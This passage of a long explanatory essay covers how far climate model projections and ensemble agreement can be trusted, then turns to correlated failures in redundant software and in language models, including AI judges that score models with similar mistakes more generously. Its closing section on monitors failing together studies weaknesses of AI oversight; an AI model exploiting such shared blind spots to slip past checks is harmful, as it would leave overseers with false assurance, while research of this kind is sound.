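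The rise from 10 to 14 makes the models look slightly better than they were. Hausfather's team also scored each projection by its error, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Some scores rose, such as Hansen's from 0.48 to 0.79, while others fell, such as the score for a 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe, from 0.84 to 0.51. Several models from the 1970s ignored the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them warm too much for a given forcing, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small and offset the first error. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, which widens the intervals and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

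The 17 projections also provide little evidence about ensembles. Three of them come from one model under different scenarios, and many of the older ones come from simple energy-balance calculations. Hausfather and colleagues left the CMIP3 average out of their main analysis because ten years of outcomes were too few to judge it. The record supports the basic physics of global warming, which even crude models captured, but it does not support the width of any ensemble's range.

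### Recent years and the CMIP ranges

Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 analysis by Zeke Hausfather, covers the later ensembles. Since 1970, the CMIP3 average has warmed at almost exactly the observed rate, the CMIP5 average about 10% faster and the CMIP6 average about 23% faster. Excluding models whose transient climate response (TCR) is outside the IPCC's likely range brings the CMIP6 average close to the CMIP5 average.

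Most of that period was already past when the centres ran these models. Even CMIP3, the oldest of the three, used observed forcing up to 2000, and modellers knew how much the world had warmed. For later years, the older ensembles look too cool. Observed trends that start after about 2003 lie above the 5–95% range of CMIP3, and those that start in roughly the past 18 years lie above the same range for CMIP5. These observed trends are close to the CMIP6 average.

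Fifteen years is too short a period to rank the ensembles, so the recent trend doesn't show that the hot models were right. In 2012, people drew the opposite conclusion from the years since 1998, when the world seemed to warm more slowly than CMIP5 models had projected. Much of that gap later went away. Some temperature records had missed rapid warming in the Arctic, the switch from ship to buoy measurements had introduced a bias, and the tropical Pacific had been in a cool phase. The world is now warming faster than CMIP5 models projected, and the gap is larger than it was then. The observed trend over 2011–2025 is about 0.4 °C per decade, but the period began with a strong La Niña, which cools the globe, and included the very warm years 2023 and 2024 near its end. Hausfather puts the part due to human influence nearer 0.3 °C per decade.

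### Regional trends

A single global number can come out right even when the map is wrong. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed how well models reproduce a wide range of observed trends. Their summary table covers 27:

- Ten are successes, in which most models get both the direction and the size right. They include global temperature, Arctic warming, total water vapour in the atmosphere and the spread of marine heatwaves.
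- Seven are partial successes, with the right direction but the wrong size.
- Six are discrepancies.
- Four are uncertain, for example because the observations are poor.

The 27 are not a random sample. Simpson and colleagues note that a discrepancy is easier to publish than a success, and that anyone who checks enough regions and variables will find some mismatches by chance. So the six don't give a failure rate. But some of them are too large to be explained by selective publication or chance.

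The most prominent is the cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific relative to the west since 1979, where most models simulate the reverse. Out of 495 simulations, only one has a trend as strong as the central estimate from one observational dataset. Even at the low end of that dataset's uncertainty, only 20 do. (Many are repeat runs of the same models, so they amount to far fewer than 495 separate tests.)

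Models simulate warming and shrinking sea ice in the Southern Ocean, but the observed surface cooled slightly and the ice expanded until a sudden decline in recent years. *Systematic Climate Model Biases in the Large-Scale Patterns of Recent Sea-Surface Temperature* (Wills et al., 2022) compared observed trends in sea temperature and air pressure for 1979–2020 with those in 16 large initial-condition ensembles. It found large-scale differences that had less than a 5% chance of arising from internal variability, as the models represent it.

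Summers in western and central Europe have warmed and dried unusually fast, and heat extremes there have increased more than is typical in models. Over dry regions, models simulate an increase in moisture in the air near the ground at close to the physical limit of about 7% per degree of warming, but observations show no increase on average. If air warms by one degree without gaining moisture, its relative humidity falls from, say, 30% to about 28%, and the air dries soil and vegetation faster. The models therefore miss this extra drying, even though they get the global total of water vapour right.

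### Whose error is it?

Before blaming the models, researchers have to consider faulty observations, wrong inputs and chance, because each of these has explained an apparent failure before.

One study had found that the coldest nights of the year were getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, contrary to the models. But weather stations had dropped out of the record in the warmer part of the region. With these gaps taken into account, the observations show slight warming and lie well within the range of 300 simulations. CMIP6 models reproduced a weakening of northern summer storms that CMIP5 models had missed, possibly because CMIP6 used better aerosol data as input, though researchers have demonstrated this with only one model.

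**The Pacific and the Southern Ocean.** Faulty observations probably don't explain the mismatch in the Pacific, since several datasets show the same pattern and air pressure has changed along with it. Chance is harder to rule out, because the 5% figure assumes that the models produce natural swings of the right size over several decades, and Wills and his co-authors accept that these may be too weak. But the mismatch is particularly large in the western Pacific and eastern Indian Ocean, where Wills thinks such swings contribute relatively little. A missing input could also explain the mismatch, since most models leave out meltwater from Antarctica.

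Seasonal forecasts provide direct evidence that the models share an error. When climate models are started from observed conditions, their forecasts drift towards wrong long-term trends strikingly similar to those in CMIP6. An error that appears within months can't come from a natural swing lasting decades. In one American model, forecasts with a much finer grid simulated less warming in both the Southern Ocean and the eastern Pacific, closer to what happened. That is only one model, and Simpson and colleagues say there is still no definitive explanation. A combination of shared error and natural variability seems most likely.

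The errors in the two regions are probably linked. In experiments, cooling the Southern Ocean also cools the South Pacific, and the South Pacific also affects the Southern Ocean through the atmosphere. The wrong pattern also seems to affect simulated trends in low cloud, the energy imbalance and southern storms, so one underlying error may explain several entries in the table.

**European heat.** The evidence is too mixed to call the excess warming a proven model error. Studies link the warming to changes in atmospheric circulation, which could be a response to forcing that models underestimate or a chance run of weather patterns. Shaw, who co-led the review, listed European summer heatwave trends among the models' successes in a 2025 talk, citing two other studies. Her assessment may differ from the review's because her examples cover Europe as a whole, while the review singles out the west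 and centre.

A shared model error is a more plausible explanation for the gap between projected and observed humidity in dry regions. Internal variability would have to hold down humidity on several continents at once, and wrong greenhouse gas inputs would also have shown up in temperature. The models may let too much water evaporate from dry ground. But humidity is harder to measure than temperature, so errors in the observations could account for part of the gap.

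### Which projections have earned trust?

Climate models have their strongest record in projecting global temperature. Published projections of its rise over several decades usually had modest errors after accounting for the forcing that actually occurred. Models also correctly projected that land and the Arctic would warm more than the global average.

In the partial successes, models predicted the direction of change better than its size. The contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics has grown, as models predicted, but by more than in most simulations. The tropical circulation has weakened as predicted, but by less than in most simulations. Arctic sea ice has also declined as expected, but the only CMIP5 runs that matched the speed of the decline simulated too much global warming.

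The same kind of compensation may affect global temperature. Models that warm the eastern Pacific more also tend to warm the globe more. Simpson and colleagues found that the real world has warmed more than this relation would imply, given its weak eastern Pacific warming. If the models had the right Pacific pattern and nothing else changed, many of them would probably warm too little. Their success with the global average therefore doesn't show that they simulate the causes of warming correctly, and it may not last if the Pacific pattern changes.

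Observations so far do not justify trusting projections that depend on the pattern of Pacific or Southern Ocean warming, or on humidity over dry land. For the Pacific, nearly all the models erred in the same direction, so a planner who treated their range as the range of possible trends would have excluded the trend that occurred.

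## What may be concluded when the models agree, and when they do not?

Climate scientists often treat agreement between models as a reason to believe a result. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2014) cites a survey of six leading climate journals, which found 118 articles since 1990 that drew confidence from such agreement. The survey paper, *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010), warned that the significance of agreement depends on how independent the models are, which the field had hardly examined. Since then, the globe has warmed as the models agreed it would, but a pattern of Pacific warming that they also agreed on has not appeared.

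Philosophers of science call a result robust if it survives changes in the way people obtain it. They have long disputed whether robustness counts as evidence, and the answer may differ from claim to claim. The two test cases here are the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet and the claim, projected by most climate models, that winter rain around the Mediterranean will decline as these gases accumulate.

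### Three arguments from agreement

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker examines three ways in which agreement between models could matter, which she relates to truth, confidence and security.

If at least one model in the set is probably right about a hypothesis, and all the models give the same answer, then that answer is probably right. The models needn't be independent, and the one that is right can be wrong about everything else. For Mediterranean rain, it only has to get the direction of change right. But the premise that at least one model is probably right needs support, either from a record of success on similar questions or from evidence that the models cover nearly all the plausible ways to build one. An ensemble of opportunity doesn't provide that coverage, and the Pacific trend shows that nearly every model can get the direction of a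 regional change wrong.

The argument about confidence uses Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H,

odds of H after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | H) / P(agreement | not H)

Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of getting the direction of a rainfall change right, and their errors are independent. If all ten project drying, the likelihood ratio in favor of drying is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, so drying becomes nearly certain even if the odds were even beforehand. But if there is also a 5% chance that the models share a fault that makes them all project drying whatever the real climate will do, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the probability of drying is only 61%. Ten independent models of this quality would rarely all be right, so their unanimity is itself a sign of a shared fault. Better models would raise the ratio, but if the chance of such a fault is c, the ratio can't exceed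 1/c, however many models agree. When c is 5% and the odds start even, the probability of drying can't rise above about 95%.

Security concerns whether the case for a conclusion still holds if an assumption turns out to be false. If a second model also projects drying but doesn't use the first model's convection formula, the case for drying no longer depends on that formula. It still depends on everything the two models share.

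Parker called her findings "disappointing". For the climate models of the time, none of the three arguments showed that agreement on an interesting hypothesis about the future made it likely to be true, or should make scientists much more confident in it. The projections may still be right, and there may be other grounds for believing them. Dethier, another philosopher, attributes the problem to agreement rather than to the models, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. Agreement is a crude summary of what the models project. If every model projects that a region will dry by more than 5%, then every model also projects that it will dry by more than 2%, so agreement is unanimous on both statements. It leaves out the size of each model's change and the reasons for it, which are also informative.

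### A common cause in varied models

Lloyd thinks philosophers should ask whether agreement supports the cause that the models have in common, instead of asking, as they have, whether it supports the models' output. Her account builds on the work of the ecologist Richard Levins, who compared models that shared some assumptions and differed in others. If the models reach the same conclusion even though their other assumptions differ, that conclusion probably depends on the shared ones.

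In climate models, what Lloyd calls the "causal core" is the absorption and emission of heat by greenhouse gases. Around it, each model has its own formulas for clouds, ocean mixing and much else. Lloyd requires evidence at several points:

- The models reproduce an observed change, such as twentieth-century warming.
- Observations or experiments support the core separately. John Tyndall showed in his laboratory in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat.
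- The varying formulas have some observational support too, even though they conflict with one another and nobody knows which is best.

Her main example comes from the IPCC's 2007 report. Fourteen models, in 58 simulations with both human and natural influences, reproduced the twentieth century's warming of about 0.8 °C. Five models, in 19 simulations with natural influences alone, were too cool. The simulations in the second group also agreed with each other, but their agreement gave no reason to trust their result, because it didn't match the observations.

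Lloyd's account works well for the greenhouse claim and explains why shared physics need not be a weakness. A common error would undermine agreement between supposedly independent measurements, but this argument is meant to test a common cause, and experiments outside the models support that cause.

The argument is weaker for how much warming to expect. Lloyd quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl, who described the models' good match with past warming as reassuring but went on to criticise that inference. In 2007 Kiehl found that models with high climate sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing, mainly because their aerosols cooled the planet more. The match is therefore much stronger evidence that greenhouse gases cause warming than it is for any one model's estimate of how much. Lehtinen similarly claims that robustness in general strengthens indirect links between evidence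 and a result without giving the result a high absolute probability.

Lloyd's account also doesn't carry over easily to Mediterranean rain. It deals with explaining past changes, and she points out that a good explanation can be a poor predictor. Exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, yet only some of the people exposed fall ill. Winter rain in the Mediterranean depends largely on where Atlantic storms go, and many influences affect their path. ONR lists several that would move the northern storm tracks towards the pole, including an expanding tropical circulation and a weaker contrast in surface temperature between latitudes. Others, including a weaker Atlantic overturning circulation, would move them towards the equator. The models have to get each effect right, as well as how the effects interact. Because the result depends on the balance of these influences and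 not on a single core, good evidence for each one wouldn't establish which way the storm tracks will move.

### What a new model can rule out

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that a new method adds support for a result if it can test a rival explanation that earlier methods had not ruled out. In the 1820s, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jittering in water, which is now called Brownian motion. One explanation was that the particles were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen could not have ruled this out, but testing ground-up minerals did, because they jittered too.

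By this standard, the number of models that agree is a poor measure of how much their agreement supports a projection. Suppose ten coarse-grid models project Mediterranean drying, and the rival explanation is that coarse grids put storms in the wrong place as the planet warms. An eleventh coarse-grid model couldn't test this explanation, even if an unrelated group had written all its code. A fine-grid version of one of the ten could, even though it would share most of its code with the original. So whether the models differ in the feature under doubt matters more than how independent they are overall.

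The greenhouse claim has passed tests of this kind. A brighter sun could also have warmed the surface, but it would have warmed the stratosphere too. Greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere, and it has cooled. That observation is stronger evidence against the solar explanation than another dozen models simulating surface warming would be.

Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, considers this explanatory view the best candidate for understanding varied evidence in the field. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, is more sceptical about extending it to models. One difficulty is that Brown could replace the pollen and leave the rest of his experiment alone, whereas two climate models differ in hundreds of ways. If the new model still shows drying, it may lack the old model's fault but have another with the same effect. Experiments that change a single formula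 within one model avoid this problem, but every run then shares that model's other faults. Scientists also have to think of a rival explanation before they can test it.

### When an ensemble can serve as a sample

Neither view produces a probability. To get one, researchers usually treat the models as a statistical sample, even though nobody drew them at random. In *When is an ensemble like a sample?* (2022), Corey Dethier argues that this isn't always a mistake. Statisticians often use nonrandom data, but they have to show that their statistical model correctly describes how the data relate to what they want to know. The same requirement applies to climate ensembles, and whether they meet it varies from case to case.

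Dethier's example is fingerprinting, the method behind many claims about the causes of warming. Researchers take the pattern of temperature change that models simulate with greenhouse gases alone, G, and the pattern with natural influences alone, N. They then look for the multiples of the two that best reproduce the observations:

observed pattern = aG + bN + internal variability

If the plausible range for *a* excludes zero, greenhouse gases contributed to the change. If it includes 1, the models' response is about the right size. The runs with constant forcing show how much internal variability to expect, and the variation that the fit leaves unexplained should resemble it.

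This makes some of the assumptions testable and shows how much an error in them would matter. Suppose the estimate of a is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2. If the models' natural swings were only half as large as the real ones, the standard error would be 0.4. Zero would still be two and a half standard errors away, so the greenhouse claim would hold even with an error that large.

For future Mediterranean rain, researchers can estimate internal variability in much the same way, but they have no observed change to compare with the models' response. The probability then depends on how they assume the models relate to reality, and the earlier section on reading the spread showed how much it changes with that assumption.

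### Disagreement on the map

Models can disagree about a region because their projections conflict, or because they all project so little change that its sign is due to chance. Early maps did not separate these cases. The rainfall maps in the IPCC's 2007 report had colour only where at least 66% of the models agreed on the direction of change, had dots where at least 90% did, and were white everywhere else (Power and colleagues, 2012).

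Power's team showed that in large parts of the white areas, the models agreed on a change close to zero, or small compared with ordinary year-to-year variations. Many readers had taken white to mean that the models contradicted each other. White areas often lay between a region of increase and a region of decrease, where the change has to pass through zero, and the zero line falls in a slightly different place in each model.

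Colour was not strong evidence of agreement either. If each of 24 independent models had an even chance of projecting wetter or drier conditions, 16 or more would agree on the direction about 15% of the time.

The IPCC's 2021 report used a scheme that accounts for the size of the change. If σ is the typical variation from year to year, chance makes a twenty-year average vary by σ/√20, and the difference between two such averages by σ√(2/20). A model's change counts as a signal if it exceeds 1.645 times this second value, or 0.52σ. Chance alone would produce a change that large only one time in ten. The maps then distinguish three cases.

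| Marking | Models showing a signal | Models agreeing on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | at least 66% | at least 80% |
| Diagonal lines | under 66% | any share |
| Crossed lines | at least 66% | under 80% |

(Some of the report's maps use a simpler version, with diagonal lines wherever fewer than 80% of the models agree on the direction.)

Only crossed lines mean that the models conflict. Areas with diagonal lines may still change. Where annual rainfall typically varies by 20%, for example, a lasting decline of 9% falls below the threshold, though it could matter a good deal for a reservoir. Plain colour is based on a count of models. It doesn't mean the projected direction has an 80% chance of being right, because the models could share an error that the map wouldn't show.

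### The range as a minimum

David Stainforth, who led the experiment on volunteers' computers, and his colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007). They argued that observations can't calibrate the models well enough to yield probabilities for the real world, because a long-range projection extrapolates to a climate that nobody has observed. An ensemble does provide a minimum range of possible outcomes, since a planner can't exclude a model's projection without a reason to discard the model. More models can widen that range, but the ensemble can't rule out outcomes beyond it.

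According to ONR's summary of this work, scientists only partly understand the slow processes that shape long-term change, and some behaviour may be missing from the models altogether.

Ice sheet modelling is an example of this. ONR notes that the IPCC's 2007 report underestimated future sea level rise because models of ice flow were incomplete. Ice models have improved, but those with grids of 10 to 20 km generally fail to reproduce the retreat of the line where an ice sheet begins to float. Researchers also disagree about whether tall ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight. Under some assumptions about the cliffs, projected sea level rise this century exceeds one metre. An ensemble that left out cliff collapse would have a narrower range.

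The full range of model results may be too wide to serve as a minimum. Every climate model is wrong in some respects, so an outcome that one produces may be impossible in the real climate. A model might, for example, reach its extreme result through a process that violates known physics. ONR accepts that planners can reasonably ignore such outliers, and the IPCC used outside evidence to narrow its temperature range when many CMIP6 models warmed too much. It is therefore best to base the minimum range only on models that have passed such checks.

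The other, practical objection is that an engineer can't decide how high to build a sea wall from a minimum alone. No wall can protect against every height of water, so physical reasoning, expert judgement or money has to set some upper limit.

### Storylines

If the probabilities are untrustworthy, planners can still work through particular futures. In *Storylines*, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events, or of plausible future ones. Researchers ask what would have to happen to produce it and whether those causes are plausible, without assigning it a probability.

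In an early application in 2017, Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd related the differences between CMIP5 models in Mediterranean winter rainfall to large-scale changes elsewhere. These included how much the upper air warms over the tropics and whether the belt of winds high above the Arctic strengthens or weakens. Combining strong and weak versions of these two changes gives four storylines. The Mediterranean dries most when the tropical air warms a lot and the Arctic winds strengthen. For the same global warming, rainfall differed between the storylines by as much as several extra degrees of warming would change it.

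A planner learns more from these storylines than from the average, which mixes models in which winds strengthen with models in which they weaken. A water company can test its reservoirs against the driest storyline, and scientists know which distant changes to watch.

The method still relies on the models for the relation between the Arctic winds and Mediterranean rain, so an error in that relation affects all four storylines. The storylines also have no probabilities, so a writer who wants to alarm or reassure readers can choose the one that suits, and readers may assume the most vivid one is the most likely.

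### Choosing without trusted probabilities

A planner who faces several possible futures and has no trusted probabilities for them still has to choose. Suppose a coastal site needs a wall, and sea level will rise either by less than a metre or by 1.8 metres. The table gives invented costs in millions, including flood damage. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for that future would have cost.

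| Option | Rise under 1 m | Rise of 1.8 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 | 220 | 160 |
| High wall | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Low wall that can be raised later | 30 | 75 | 15 |

A planner who wants the lowest worst-case cost builds the high wall, while one who wants the smallest regret builds the wall that can be raised. A planner can also use a rough probability. The raisable wall has the lowest expected cost of the three if the chance of the larger rise is between about 6% and 67%, so the planner only needs to know whether the probability falls in that range.

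Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, does this on a large scale. Analysts test each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of climate projections and other assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then change the plan or judge whether those conditions are plausible. London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan extends the idea of the raisable wall to a sequence of measures, from maintaining the present defences to a possible new barrier, and ties the decisions to observed sea level.

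All these rules depend on which futures are listed. If the sea could rise by 2.5 metres and the list omits that case, every wall in the example might fail, and a search for the lowest worst-case cost would not show it. For long-lived structures, planners therefore often add a high-end case from outside the ensemble, such as one based on the fastest plausible loss of ice.

### A nuclear site

These problems are acute in nuclear safety. New power stations are close to sea level, and ONR says risk managers increasingly have to assess events with a 1 in 10,000 chance. No climate ensemble can directly provide a probability that small.

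Doubt about the models can easily matter more than the figure they produce. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a dangerous flood at 1 in 10,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000, which is double the original estimate.

ONR's review doesn't recommend a single method for dealing with this. There is no agreed way to weight the models, so the review cites the IPCC's advice to add expert judgement to the numbers. It concludes that decisions have to be robust to the uncertainty and that this will inevitably cost more.

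The review also describes a way to save money, since builders need not protect against an extreme projection if investigators can show that it comes from an unrealistic process. That is sensible, but the method is one-sided if they examine only the extreme models. A moderate projection can also come from an unrealistic process, and nobody has a financial reason to check. For a nuclear site, investigators should examine the models in the middle of the range too, and they shouldn't treat discarding a model as evidence that its outcome couldn't happen some other way.

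### Can a tiny error ruin a probability?

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith questioned whether even much better models would give trustworthy probabilities. Forecasters already allow for chaos by running a model from many slightly different starting conditions and reporting probabilities. Frigg's group argued that small errors in a nonlinear model's equations can make those probabilities badly misleading. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

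Their example is a pond of fish. Let x be the population as a fraction of its maximum. The model gives the next value as

y = 4x(1 − x)

while the real population follows a slightly different equation, which can be written as y − 0.02y(1 − y). The two never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step.

If the model and the pond both start at 0.3, they are at 0.994 and 0.993 after three steps, 0.45 and 0.35 after eight, and 0.04 and 0.35 after ten. Forecasting probabilities instead of a single value doesn't help. If the forecaster knows only that the starting value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, the model's runs after eight steps lie between about 0.42 and 0.48. The real population lies between 0.32 and 0.37, where the forecast puts no probability. Someone who used the model's probabilities to set betting odds could soon go bankrupt.

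Frigg, Smith and Stainforth used this reasoning to criticize UKCP09, a set of British climate projections from 2009 that gave probabilities of local changes on a 25 km grid for most of the 21st century.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that an example of this kind doesn't show that climate projections have the same problem. How much a structural error matters depends on the error, the quantity in question and the time scale. In the fish equations, for example, the model's population averages 0.500 over a very long run, and a first-order calculation puts the pond's average at about 0.4975. The error that ruined the forecast after eight steps therefore changes the long-run average by about half a per cent. Climate projections mostly concern averages and how they respond to forcing, and conservation of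 energy limits how far these can stray.

In *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2019), Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg examined the mathematics that seemed to show the effect was general. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its behaviour. Many systems lack this property, but the theorems concern whether two systems' behaviour can be matched qualitatively. They don't establish how far apart the systems' forecasts will be after a given time, or that large differences are typical.

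The critics seem right that nobody has established the hawkmoth effect as a general feature of climate models. The record of global temperature projections also counts against a severe effect on those projections. But the critics haven't shown that regional probabilities are reliable. The gap in sensitivity between the related models CESM2 and NorESM2-LM suggests that modest differences in structure or tuning can have large effects. Researchers can investigate such cases by changing one formula at a time and checking how much the projected distribution of, say, Mediterranean rainfall shifts.

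A small error could plausibly have large effects in the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. According to ONR, the circulation probably has two stable states, one strong and one weak. Its simulated strength in CMIP6 ranges from 10 to 31 million cubic metres a second, and the IPCC has only medium confidence that it won't collapse abruptly before 2100. If the real circulation is close to a threshold, a modest error in the supply of fresh water could put a model on the wrong side of it, and the Atlantic storms that bring winter rain to the Mediterranean would also shift.

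## Do separately built AI models fail independently?

Engineers faced this question with ordinary software long before AI models were in wide use. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together in only about three runs in a million. Airbus put two separately written programs in charge of the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much.

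In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a large test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and checked the output against a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

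Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. Given the programs' individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such cases if they failed independently. A shared classroom doesn't explain the excess, because one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, when we would expect about two if their failures were independent.

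About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students computed the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases too.

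Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that if someone picks three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them will fail in about 37 cases per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the figure would be about one, so multiplying their failure rates would have underestimated how often voting fails by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

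### Why teams that never meet make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already provided a theory of such coincident errors. Its key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams that work in complete isolation both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

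P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 10% of inputs are tricky, each program fails on a tricky input with probability 10%, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.1%.

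Adding versions can also make failure more likely. On an input where θ is 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time, but a majority of three fails 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under which several versions are better than one.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty:

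P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B and vice versa, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the straight-line problem, a student could have checked whether the triangle formed by the three points had zero area, which involves no 180-degree case to forget. This method would have its own weak spots, perhaps rounding errors in very small triangles, but there is no reason for them to coincide with those of the angle method.

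*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson suggest this could happen if tests and compilers catch the unusual faults more easily and leave the common ones behind.

Independence is also very hard to show when failures are rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs, so a tester would need several hundred million runs to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for it to be taken as given.

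### Three models and one hazard

The same arithmetic applies to AI models that check for danger. Suppose three models each miss a hazard 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.1% of cases. Now suppose a fifth of each model's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the data that all three learned from. That cause makes all three miss the hazard in 2% of cases, and their separate misses coincide in another 0.05%.

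| Number of models | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding a third model lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points, and adding a fourth and fifth lowers it by only another 0.05. Improving the individual models also helps little unless it reduces the common cause. With three models, halving the separate misses only lowers the total from 2.05% to 2.01%, while halving the common cause lowers it to 1.05%. The size of the common share is therefore the most important thing to measure, and the best data on it come from language models.

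### Language models that give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs of the 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

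Pairs of models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, agreed more often. Errors also coincided more between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared origins.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the team measured agreement beyond that level:

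κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so κ is zero for such a pair. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. κ rose with the models' accuracy.

Shared errors matter when one AI model judges another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the team controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

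### Are some questions just hard?

If Eckhardt and Lee are right, models would fail together on hard questions even if nothing connected them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for this by giving each question its own difficulty. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim's team.) The excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of HELM models it became slightly negative. Some excess correlation remained on Hugging Face, where the models seemed to cluster by developer and model family.

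They point out a weakness in their baseline. It estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a misconception, the question just looks hard. To demonstrate this, they trained 40 random forests, a single type of statistical model, to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed independent when analysed alone, but their correlation appeared when the team added other types of model that found different cases hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. Climate scientists have the same difficulty, since whether two climate models count as independent depends on what one takes as known.

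For someone who relies on a vote, though, the cause of a joint failure makes no difference, and Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. The cause does affect the remedy. Removing near-copies helps if the models inherited an error from one another, but if the question is hard for every language model, the user needs a different kind of check.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) partly avoids the circularity by using human disagreement to measure how hard each item is for people. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, 100 people had made the same judgment. The majority of the models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority would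 have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli divided the pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli uses the same formula for the effective number as the section on climate models and finds that the nine judges amount to 2.2 independent ones. A panel with the same average correlation could not exceed 2.6, however many judges it had. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard a sentence is for a language model, and the majority label is debatable on sentences that people dispute. Both problems could make the judges look less independent than they are. But even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

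Other results from 2026 point the same way, though some come from small models or narrow tasks:

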